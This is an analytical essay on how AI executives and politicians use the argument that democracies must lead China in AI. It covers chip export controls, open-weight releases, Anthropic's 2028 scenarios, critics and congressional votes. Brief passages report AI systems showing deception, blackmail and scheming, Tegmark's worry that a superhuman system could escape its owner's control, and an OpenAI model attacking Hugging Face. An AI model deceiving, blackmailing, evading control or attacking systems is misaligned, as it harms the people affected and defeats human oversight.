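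Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country with better AI from conquering one without it, though some people think they would. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, attack the satellites that detect launches or influence the people who operate the weapons. It might also let a country take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that these things may not be feasible, but says the stakes are too high to assume they aren't.

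His argument about repression has a different weakness. If AI can replace the people who carry out repression, there is good reason to fear the Chinese government having it, but a democratic lead would not prevent that. If China were one or two years behind, it could automate repression one or two years later. He says himself that an AI-enabled dictatorship may be the default outcome within China, and that a world divided into rival blocs with powerful AI would leave each free to repress its own people. Preventing this would require a successful bargain, or denying China chips for much longer than he thinks possible.

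### What democracies should not do with AI

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies, which he says are awkward for him to include. He includes democracies for the same reason he fears autocracies. A small number of people could operate AI tools, so a government might no longer need the soldiers and officials who would refuse an illegal order.

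He therefore wants democracies to use AI for national defense except where that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI have legitimate uses, but he wants strong safeguards and worries about leaving too few "fingers on the button". He thinks existing law is not enough. For instance, the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now no agency could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of much of the population.

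In June Amodei turned some of this into proposals. He proposed that the United States ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing adverse action by the government, such as a prosecution, would be entitled to AI at least as capable as the AI the government was using against them.

A month after the January essay, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two of these uses. Anthropic lost favor in Washington by refusing to allow them, which is good evidence that Amodei means what he says about limits. The dispute is also a problem for his sixth premise, because the elected government of the leading country rejected his limits. Its lead did not ensure that it would adopt the rules he hopes democracies will write.

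Amodei is also more cautious than OpenAI about where to build data centers. He thinks it is risky to build very large ones in countries with weak legal protections, because governments there could seize them, although he accepts that such projects might help democracies compete. The same tradeoff applies to OpenAI's partnership with the United Arab Emirates.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

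In a paper published on May 14, 2026, Anthropic turned the argument into policy proposals for the US government. It said that if the United States and its allies act soon, it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. It estimated the American lead at the time as several months or more, but called such estimates uncertain.

The paper divides the competition into four fronts:

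- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips, data centers and models the world economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

Anthropic considers model intelligence most important because better models also help with adoption and exports. But it warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

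In the good scenario for 2028, policymakers have tightened the controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. Only American labs work at the frontier, and China will not have comparable systems until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a few autocracies, and the United States has gained leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

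In the bad scenario, policymakers have left the loopholes open or loosened the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers have gained more access to foreign infrastructure. Chinese labs use American chips at home, which allows Huawei and Alibaba to export data centers built on older Chinese chips, mostly to poorer countries.

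The American lead of a few months in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028 would be close to the one it reported in May 2026, so the scenario is partly a continuation of the present. Anthropic still counts it as a failure, which is a much more demanding standard than staying ahead. The two scenarios also tie each policy to a single outcome, though China might catch up through better methods despite tighter controls, or American labs might pull away under looser ones because they have more money. Anthropic discusses the first possibility elsewhere in the paper, and argues that labs need large amounts of compute to discover better methods. But a reader who sees only the scenarios could take tighter controls to be sufficient.

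Anthropic asks policymakers to close the gaps that allow smuggling, remote use of chips abroad and sales of chipmaking equipment, and to increase funding for enforcement. It also wants them to deter distillation, a dispute covered in a later section, and to make it easier for American labs to share information about it. Finally, it asks them to keep supporting exports of American AI. The paper sets aside resilience, and none of these requests deals with it, although Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He addressed that subject a month later in his June essay, proposing measures such as insurance for workers who have to accept lower pay.

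In the paper, Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so Nvidia would make about 25 times as much as Huawei in the first year and 50 times as much in the second. These are forecasts based on the two companies' plans. Huawei could still make more chips each year, because its falling share means only that Nvidia's output would grow faster. The forecasts also don't measure how much compute Chinese labs can use, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese labs have other suppliers, stockpiles, and smuggled and rented chips. Anthropic also cites a more relevant estimate, that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthened its restrictions.

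### How long a lead is long enough?

Amodei and Anthropic have described the lead they want in several ways:

| Date | Source | What being ahead means |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | A clear advantage, even a temporary one |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Only the US and its allies have the millions of chips that powerful AI requires |
| January 2026 | Amodei | A delay of a few years at most for authoritarian countries |
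| May 2026 | Anthropic | Models 12 to 24 months ahead |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Three years, in the comparison with Marines and swordsmen |

Critics can fairly say that he has never settled on a definition of "lead". A lead in chips, a lead in models and military superiority are different things. The comparison with the Marines also relies on a gap at least a year longer than the one Anthropic thinks is achievable.

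Still, tighter controls could plausibly deliver a lead of 12 to 24 months. Suppose a Chinese developer has one-eleventh of an American competitor's compute, and the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated in 2025. The Chinese developer would need about 21 months to be able to train what the American one can train today. If its supply of chips also tripled every year, it would need just under 12 months. This rough calculation assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to training and that new methods spread immediately. Distillation or theft would shorten the delay, and AI that speeds up its own development might lengthen it.

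The purpose of the lead is less clear. Amodei describes it as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. Anthropic also wants to use it as leverage over Beijing, and says engagement on safety has the best prospects when the American advantage is large. But using months of the lead for extra testing would reduce that leverage. In Anthropic's good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so democracies appear to have used little of it to build more carefully.

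American companies would also have to agree to use the buffer. Keeping chips from China does not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing one another. Amodei argues that the law should bind them all, and in June he proposed rules modeled on those for aircraft. Independent evaluators would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. This proposal is much closer to what Altman told the Senate in 2023 than to what he told it in 2025. Without similar rules, the company in the greatest hurry would probably use up the buffer.

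Anthropic objects to the word "race" and says the contest has no finish line. If so, democracies would have to keep their lead indefinitely, but Amodei thinks controls can provide one for a few years. Either AI that builds AI must keep extending the lead, or democracies must get something lasting in return for it, such as an agreement or a coalition that most countries have joined.

### Who would control the winner's system?

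Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, attacked the entente strategy the same month Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he called the strategy a delusion and argued that it was against America's security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He wrote that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence.

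He objects that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than people. Unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, the winner of this one would have a system that might not obey it, and both countries would lose. The entente strategy assumes that the control problem has already been solved, because it treats powerful AI as something its owner can use to deter enemies or reward allies.

Amodei warned in January 2026 that AI systems had already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and that training them was more like growing something than building it. But he does not think catastrophe is inevitable, or that theory alone can show it to be probable. He thought trying to stop the technology was hopeless, because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement. He acknowledged a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and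 staying ahead. In September 2026 he called for developers to pace their work at the frontier, a change covered in the later discussion of cooperation on safety.

The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Someone who thinks a lasting AI-powered dictatorship is likely, and loss of control fairly unlikely, will accept some risk of losing control to avoid the dictatorship. That risk makes no sense to someone who expects that nobody could control such a system, because a dictator would gain nothing from it either. Amodei has to show that a year or two of extra care would make powerful AI safe. He gives reasons for hope, such as progress in understanding what happens inside models, but nobody yet knows how long the work will take.

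Tegmark is most persuasive against the strategy's call to scale up quickly, and less so against keeping chips from China. If powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it, fewer builders are probably better than more, so someone who shares his fears could support export controls while opposing the race. The controls might backfire, though, if they convinced Beijing that Washington wanted military dominance and ruled out an agreement to stop.

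### Good states and bad states

In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026), the left-wing magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of seeing the world as a struggle between good democracies and bad autocracies. The magazine argues that autocracy is about how a country treats its own people, while other countries should care about whether it is aggressive. By that measure, it argues, the United States is the greater danger, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after September 11, the capture of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland.

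"Autocratic" and "aggressive" do mean different things, and Amodei moves between them too easily. In 2025 he wrote that China's government had "behaved aggressively on the world stage" and would be far less restrained if its AI matched America's, but he gave no examples. The magazine's comparison is also selective, because it calls the threat from China baseless without mentioning Taiwan, which Amodei names as a democracy already under cyberattack. A reader can accept all of its American examples and still not want China's government to have the most powerful AI.

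Current Affairs makes a stronger point about the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself because another's defensive measures look like preparations for attack. It notes that the word "entente" recalls the alliances of 1914, when a local crisis drew in most of Europe. Amodei's coalition would seek military superiority, restrict its adversary's economy and try to spread democracy, and Chinese leaders could reasonably see that as a threat. The magazine complains that Amodei never discusses this possibility, and he does write little in the essays about how China might respond, apart from making its own chips or eventually accepting the deal.

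Amodei says he singles out China because it is the country that most combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, not out of hostility. He thinks its own people are the most likely victims. He described DeepSeek's staff as smart, curious researchers and said he did not see the company as an adversary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the January 2026 essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei's view of China was consistent, but by 2026 he was writing much more about the danger from democratic governments, and he noted that safeguards were already eroding in some of them.

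In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needed checks on its power. Elected governments would test the companies' models, block them if necessary, and coordinate these rules across the coalition, while courts and legislatures would restrain the governments. The case for democratic leadership would then rest on institutions that can restrain their own leaders, and it would be weaker in any democracy where they had stopped doing so. The arrangement would exclude China unless it accepted the coalition's terms. However, Amodei wrote in January that even dictatorships do not want terrorists to have biological weapons, and he thought rivals might be able to agree on restraint in this narrow area.

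## How do Meta and other American companies use the same argument?

Altman wants to keep model weights from China, and Amodei wants to keep chips from it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also argued that democracies should lead, but he concluded that American companies should give their weights away. He made the case in an open letter on July 23, 2024, two days before Altman's op-ed. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, its most capable model until then, on the same day as the letter.

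Zuckerberg thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies are skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are badly prepared to stop a theft. He therefore expected that if models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would not. He also thought the United States owed its advantage to open, decentralized innovation and might not lead at all without it. He wanted American companies to work closely with the US and allied governments so that they could use each advance first.

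The point about theft is weaker than it looks. A spy has to find a way in, may get caught, and gets only one version of one model, while anyone can download published weights on the day of release. Companies can also improve their security, and Altman was asking for public help to do that. If stealing weights were so easy, Chinese labs would have less reason to run the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complains about.

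Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had commercial reasons for giving its models away. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by doing this. He also didn't want to depend on another company's AI, because Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build.

### Llama and the two militaries

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce them once people had downloaded the weights. Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so much in its own AI.

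Three days later Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change and wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that the data company Scale AI was already adapting Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received similar access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. In September 2025 the agency that handles much of the federal government's purchasing made Llama easier for every department to use. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) called this a crucial step in advancing America's global AI leadership.

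Clegg also gave the fullest version of Meta's geopolitical argument. He expected the world to settle on a common open standard as open models improved, just as it had with the Linux operating system and Android, Google's phone software. He thought this would happen whether or not the United States took part. Manufacturers, banks and online shops would build on the standard, so he argued that America and other democracies had an interest in American open models beating Chinese ones.

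Android is an awkward example for him. Its open-source core helped Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and Xiaomi sell phones around the world. When Washington cut Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019, Huawei's new phones lost Google's app store and other proprietary services but could still use the open-source core. America's leverage came from the parts Google had kept closed. If the world standardized on Llama, Washington would have very little to withhold. Washington would still gain some influence, because developers would get used to American tools and many users would never change the default behavior Meta had trained into the model.

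In January 2025, DeepSeek published smaller versions of R1, some of which it had built on Llama. This made China's best-known lab a user of the American standard, but it also meant that the lab had less development work to do because of Meta.

### Meta's retreat and return

In *AI for all*, a paid message on the news site Axios, Meta said Llama had been downloaded more than a billion times and called open-source AI essential to continued American leadership. But Meta's commitment to releasing weights didn't last. In July 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful*, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's reorganized AI division, came out in April 2026 with closed weights.

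Accounts differ on why Meta declined to release the weights. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*, Meta cited safety. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributed the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. Both explanations could be true. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities made release irresponsible, and models had become much more capable since then.

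Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on August 5, 2026, with closed weights and no mention of opening them. On August 10 it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Safety does not explain why Meta returned to open weights so quickly. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, noted that a change of strategy within five days looks like a response to something. He also noted that promising "a version" of the larger model allowed Meta to withhold part of it.

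If American leadership required open weights in 2024, it presumably still required them in April 2026, when Chinese open models were much stronger. Meta withheld the weights of its best model anyway. This suggests that Meta will follow the argument only when its other interests allow, though it doesn't refute the argument.

Zuckerberg published Meta's long essay *The Future is for Everyone* alongside Muse Glimmer. He listed American and democratic leadership as one of several concerns, but gave much more space to the danger that a few companies, governments or AI systems might control superintelligence. He proposed giving superintelligence to everyone. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today.

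If wide distribution makes AI safe, that reasoning would seem to apply across national borders, so a Chinese ministry with a superintelligent lawyer or hacker would be part of the balance. Zuckerberg answers that defenders must always have more resources than attackers, and that more compute lets them get more intelligence out of the same model. This fits with his position, which Patience lists among the essay's policy requests, that the United States should keep its export controls on chips. China could then have the weights but run fewer copies. Wide distribution and export controls are more coherent together than either policy is alone, but the combination depends on the controls working, and Anthropic's evidence of smuggling and of chips rented abroad counts against that.

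Zuckerberg wanted the US government to relax restrictions on training data, which he said put American labs at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Authors have sued Meta for training models on their books, so it would benefit considerably from looser rules. He defended distillation, which Meta had used to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. He also complained that building data centers was harder in the United States than in China. He had earlier made the same kind of argument about China to oppose a breakup of Facebook.

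He opposed a rigid schedule for government review of new models, warning that even a month's delay could add "significant risk to American leadership", according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). But Meta had by then withheld Muse Spark's weights for four months. The administration had already told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The exemption is odd because an open-weight release is the only kind that a developer cannot take back.

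Patience explains why this agenda suits Meta. Every lab has already paid to train its models, so the cost that matters in publishing them is the revenue it gives up. Meta gives up very little because it was never likely to sell much access to a model of Muse Glimmer's size. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on such sales, and free models lower the price of simpler tasks. Meta also saves money whenever people run a model on their own hardware, but it learns nothing from how they use it.

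### How Chinese open models changed the argument

The rivalry with China can also be used to argue against open weights, on the grounds that they give China American capability. In 2024 this was a strong objection. Meta had trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. A Chinese lab that downloaded the model got much of the benefit of those chips without owning them. Anyone who takes export controls as seriously as Amodei does has reason to see open weights as a way around them.

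DeepSeek's R1 weakened the objection, because a Chinese lab now had a strong open model. An American company that kept a comparable model closed would no longer deny China much, and people elsewhere who wanted a free model would download the Chinese one. The argument shifted from keeping American models closed to developing American open models, a position the Trump administration endorsed in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

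OpenAI also returned to releasing open models. Less than two weeks after R1 appeared, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about them. On August 5, 2025, the company published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack created in the United States and based on democratic values. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a more capable model, and kept its weights closed.

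Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They compared the result with open models that were already available, including Chinese ones, and concluded that gpt-oss added little risk. This is a sensible way to measure the extra harm from a release, but it also means that each new open model, Chinese or American, makes the next one look safer, even if together they have made the world more dangerous.

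By August 2026, Chinese companies led in open-weight models. Business Standard named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the top American systems, and Patience noted that Chinese models had taken a large share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, while Llama stalled. When an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because American closed models restricted cybersecurity work. This incident supports the case for American open models better than any forecast about standards, because an American company had an urgent need that no closed American model met.

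Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that banning Chinese models was "not an effective solution" and that the United States should find out where it was behind and fix that, as The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026) reported. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open-weights letter of that July, published by Microsoft, made a similar case. The signatories argued that open models keep prices down, help defenders find weaknesses and let organizations control their own data. They conceded that open weights carry real risks, but thought that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

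The letter never mentions China. Its signatories warn only that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Twenty-five organizations signed at first, and a later version has more than 200 signatories, including Mistral of France, Siemens of Germany, and Lenovo, a computer maker with roots in Beijing. Evidently, companies from outside the United States, and even from outside democracies, can benefit from American leadership in open weights. The Next Web divided the industry into two camps, with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Musk for open weights and OpenAI and Anthropic for tighter controls on the most capable systems. The division is less clear than that, because OpenAI signed the letter, as did Google, which keeps its best models closed.

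In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) present the investor's case on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They expect open tools to become the cornerstone of AI development worldwide because such tools are cheap and easy to modify, so they think the contest is partly about who builds the best platform for other people's models. The firm backs start-ups that would otherwise pay OpenAI or Anthropic for access.

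All these arguments face the same difficulty, which is that Chinese labs learn the most from American open models that are better than anything China has. Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, and they probably have to be if other countries are to choose them over Chinese ones. Publishing Muse Glimmer helps Chinese labs little, since it competes with a Chinese model of about the same size. Publishing a Muse Spark that beat Kimi K3 would help them more. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much the United States gains from supplying the world's free models, which nobody in this debate has quantified.

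### Google, Scale AI and Musk

Google made the democratic argument as it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote on the company's blog that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments that shared these values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The same day, Google removed the pledge from its AI principles. It had made the pledge in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage.

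The new principles promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, which may be adequate. A democracy needs somebody to build its weapons, but the view that democracies should lead in AI doesn't require any particular company to be willing to build them, or to drop its limits on surveillance. Amodei shares that view, and a year later he accepted a damaging fight with the Pentagon rather than permit two uses he objected to.

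Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, used much blunter language. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America must win the AI war". In an accompanying letter, he called for more government spending on data and computing power. Scale sold training data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon, so it could expect some of that money.

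"War" suggests an enemy to defeat and an end to the fighting, which is more than Anthropic means by a contest. Wang didn't use the war framing consistently. That March he, Eric Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned in a strategy paper that a country that tried to gain an AI monopoly would invite its rivals to sabotage the attempt. He joined Meta as chief AI officer the same year, when the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale (Fortune, 2026). Although he had called for victory in an AI war, he soon confirmed Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 for anyone to download, including Chinese labs.

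Elon Musk talks about China mostly as an industrial competitor. In August 2025 he predicted that Chinese companies would be xAI's toughest competition, because China has so much more electricity and is very good at building hardware. That argument doesn't depend on China's political system. Musk also has a large Tesla factory in Shanghai, which gives him a reason to avoid describing AI as a contest between political systems. SpaceX, the parent of his AI business, signed the open-weights letter.

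### Huang's case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants to sell China the AI chips that Amodei most wants to withhold, and he too says this will keep America ahead. He repeated the case to Congress in December 2026, after a scandal over smuggled chips had strengthened support for two bipartisan bills to tighten export controls. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports his argument, which is roughly that China will get its AI chips from somebody, and that if American companies cannot sell there, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will have the market to themselves and use it to become competitive abroad. He says American sales would keep Chinese developers building on American technology and give the United States some influence over them.

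Before meeting Republican senators in December 2025, Huang said that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). But he also said that Nvidia could not sell China degraded chips, because Chinese buyers would refuse them. That leaves a fairly narrow range of chips that are good enough for Chinese labs to want but not as good as those American companies have. Nvidia is trying to stay within that range with the H200, which is powerful but not its most advanced chip.

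Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Huang has estimated China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it is effectively closed to American industry. His argument could still be right, and the part about Chinese chipmakers is plausible because protected markets have helped many young industries grow.

Recent events have weakened Huang's argument, though. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted them, as Nvidia acknowledged in a securities filing in August 2026. China evidently does not want to depend on American chips, and it is supporting its own chipmakers even when it could buy from Nvidia. Beijing probably learned some of this caution from years of American controls, as Huang could reply, but selling it more chips now would not undo that. In late 2026, during the 11 days between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement,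 Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

The financier Louis-Vincent Gave compared Huang's plan to a drug dealer's: Nvidia gets China hooked, which gives America power over it. Amodei had made the same comparison in January 2026, when he objected that sales would only help a chip industry China was determined to build anyway. Beijing's restrictions support his claim that China is determined to build one, but how much the sales would help depends on how many chips arrive.

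Huang and Zuckerberg both argue that China will have the technology in any case, and that America does best if the world builds on the American version. But Zuckerberg applies this argument to models and wants the controls on chips to stay. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and may not mind if Chinese companies cannot bid for the same hardware. Huang told senators that open models were important to America's freedom to innovate, according to NDTV Profit's *Under Oath, Jensen Huang Says He Believes Nvidia Chips Are Being Smuggled*. Open models may also help Nvidia, because people who download them need chips to run them.

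| Speaker | Threat named | Remedy asked | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Authoritarian governments that lead in AI and use it to entrench their power | Data centers, power plants, clearer export rules and a US-led coalition | OpenAI and its infrastructure partners; partner countries that want computing capacity |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A Chinese government that dominates other countries and automates repression | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, binding safety tests | American labs that sell closed models; the public, if companies use the lead for safety; Nvidia loses sales |
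| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Chinese open models becoming the world's standard; a few labs controlling superintelligence | Looser rules on training data, freedom to distill, no fixed review schedule, continued chip controls | Meta; anyone who wants free models, including Chinese labs |
| Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, Google | A global competition for AI leadership, with no country named | Cooperation between companies and governments that share democratic values | Google, which can take on military work it had ruled out; the Pentagon |
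| Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI | Losing an "AI war" | Federal spending on data and computing power | Scale AI and other government suppliers |
| Elon Musk, xAI | China's advantage in electricity and hardware | No restrictions on open weights, through SpaceX's signature | His own AI business; other developers of open models |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Chinese chipmakers supplying the world's AI | Permission to sell chips to China, within limits | Nvidia; Chinese labs that are short of compute |

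## Does the argument bring Republicans and Democrats together?

Hardly anyone in Washington says that China should win at AI, but politicians disagree about what to do. In November 2026, a conservative website and a conservative think tank drew opposite conclusions from the race with China within a week of each other. A former congressman argued in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that new limits on chip exports could weaken the companies "we need to win the AI race against China". Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

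People also draw different conclusions about regulation from this premise. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. Amodei fears the same outcome but wants mandatory safety tests. He thinks strict export controls would lengthen America's lead enough for its companies to work more carefully, and he calls the combination "the best of both worlds", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

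### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Democratic senators accepted the premise early. Leach studied hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee while Democrats controlled the chamber. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three ideas came up often: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the third idea "AI nationalism", using the term more broadly than Hogarth does.

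Rijul Gupta, who runs the start-up Deep Media, warned the senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach". He meant state-directed regulation, which he contrasted with America's market-driven tradition. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building Communist Party values into its AI and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open societies and democracy.

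Gupta used China as an example of bad regulation, while Coons described it as a competitor with bad values. Gupta's argument is weak against any particular rule, because a safety test isn't harmful just because China also requires one. Coons's argument doesn't settle which policy to adopt, since a government could promote democratic AI through subsidies, standards or binding law.

Leach concludes that AI nationalism helps to shut out criticism of the technology. Her examples support this for some witnesses, but Altman asked for a licensing agency at the first of these hearings, so accepting the premise did not commit anyone to light regulation. The study also can't show how the parties differed, because Leach doesn't count how often each party used the theme and the senators she quotes on it are all Democrats. She gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so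 her findings are better read as examples than as measurements.

### How Congress has voted

On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a license before a Chinese company rents restricted chips in a data center abroad. Democrats voted 202–0 for it and Republicans 167–22, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026).

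In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), both parties talked about China but blamed different people. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, summed up the bill as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said Trump had repealed President Biden's rule on remote access without replacing it and was auctioning chips to the highest bidder in the Gulf. He wanted the vote to send Trump a message. Both sides could easily support the bill because it gave the Commerce Department a power without requiring the department to use it.

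Nine days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47–0 for a report on China's AI capabilities. It also voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would require licenses to export certain chips, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. The act, which the White House opposed, would also give Congress notice of planned sales and a way to block them, much as it has with major arms sales.

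Republicans outside the committee were more divided. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) described a public argument between Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who wrote the bill, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Sacks endorsed a post claiming the bill would limit Trump's authority. The activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", and Mast said her criticism was Nvidia's lobbying material. Each side accused the other of helping China. Loomer also warned that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, could approve chip sales to China if his party won the House. After his party won, Jeffries said he strongly supported the restrictions.

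Supporters of the bill adapted their case to the audience. Before the committee vote, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Republicans in a fact sheet that the bill would advance Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

The same committee voted 43–0 in April for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the bill would have the government assess attempts to copy American models through distillation, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. The White House issued its own memorandum on the problem the day after the vote. Republicans and Democrats agreed easily here because the bill would mostly burden foreign companies.

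Committee votes overstate how much Congress will do. In October 2025 the Senate passed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese customers could. Jim Banks of Indiana, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, a Democrat, sponsored it. Negotiators then dropped it from the annual defense bill after the White House objected, though both sides of the dispute still wanted to beat China.

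The premise has had even less success in winning federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a much larger bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race without it, but Congress did not enact it (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The China argument was a poor case for the moratorium. Fifty different sets of rules could plausibly slow companies down, but that is a reason to replace them with one federal standard, which the moratorium would not have supplied.

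### Would safety rules lose the race?

The case for lighter regulation has force because complying with rules takes staff and time, and if AI determines the balance of power, even a small delay might matter. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In the same speech, he warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for military and surveillance purposes. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

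Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if moving faster produces a lasting lead, regulation substantially slows innovation, and the extra speed improves national security more than the lost safeguards would have.

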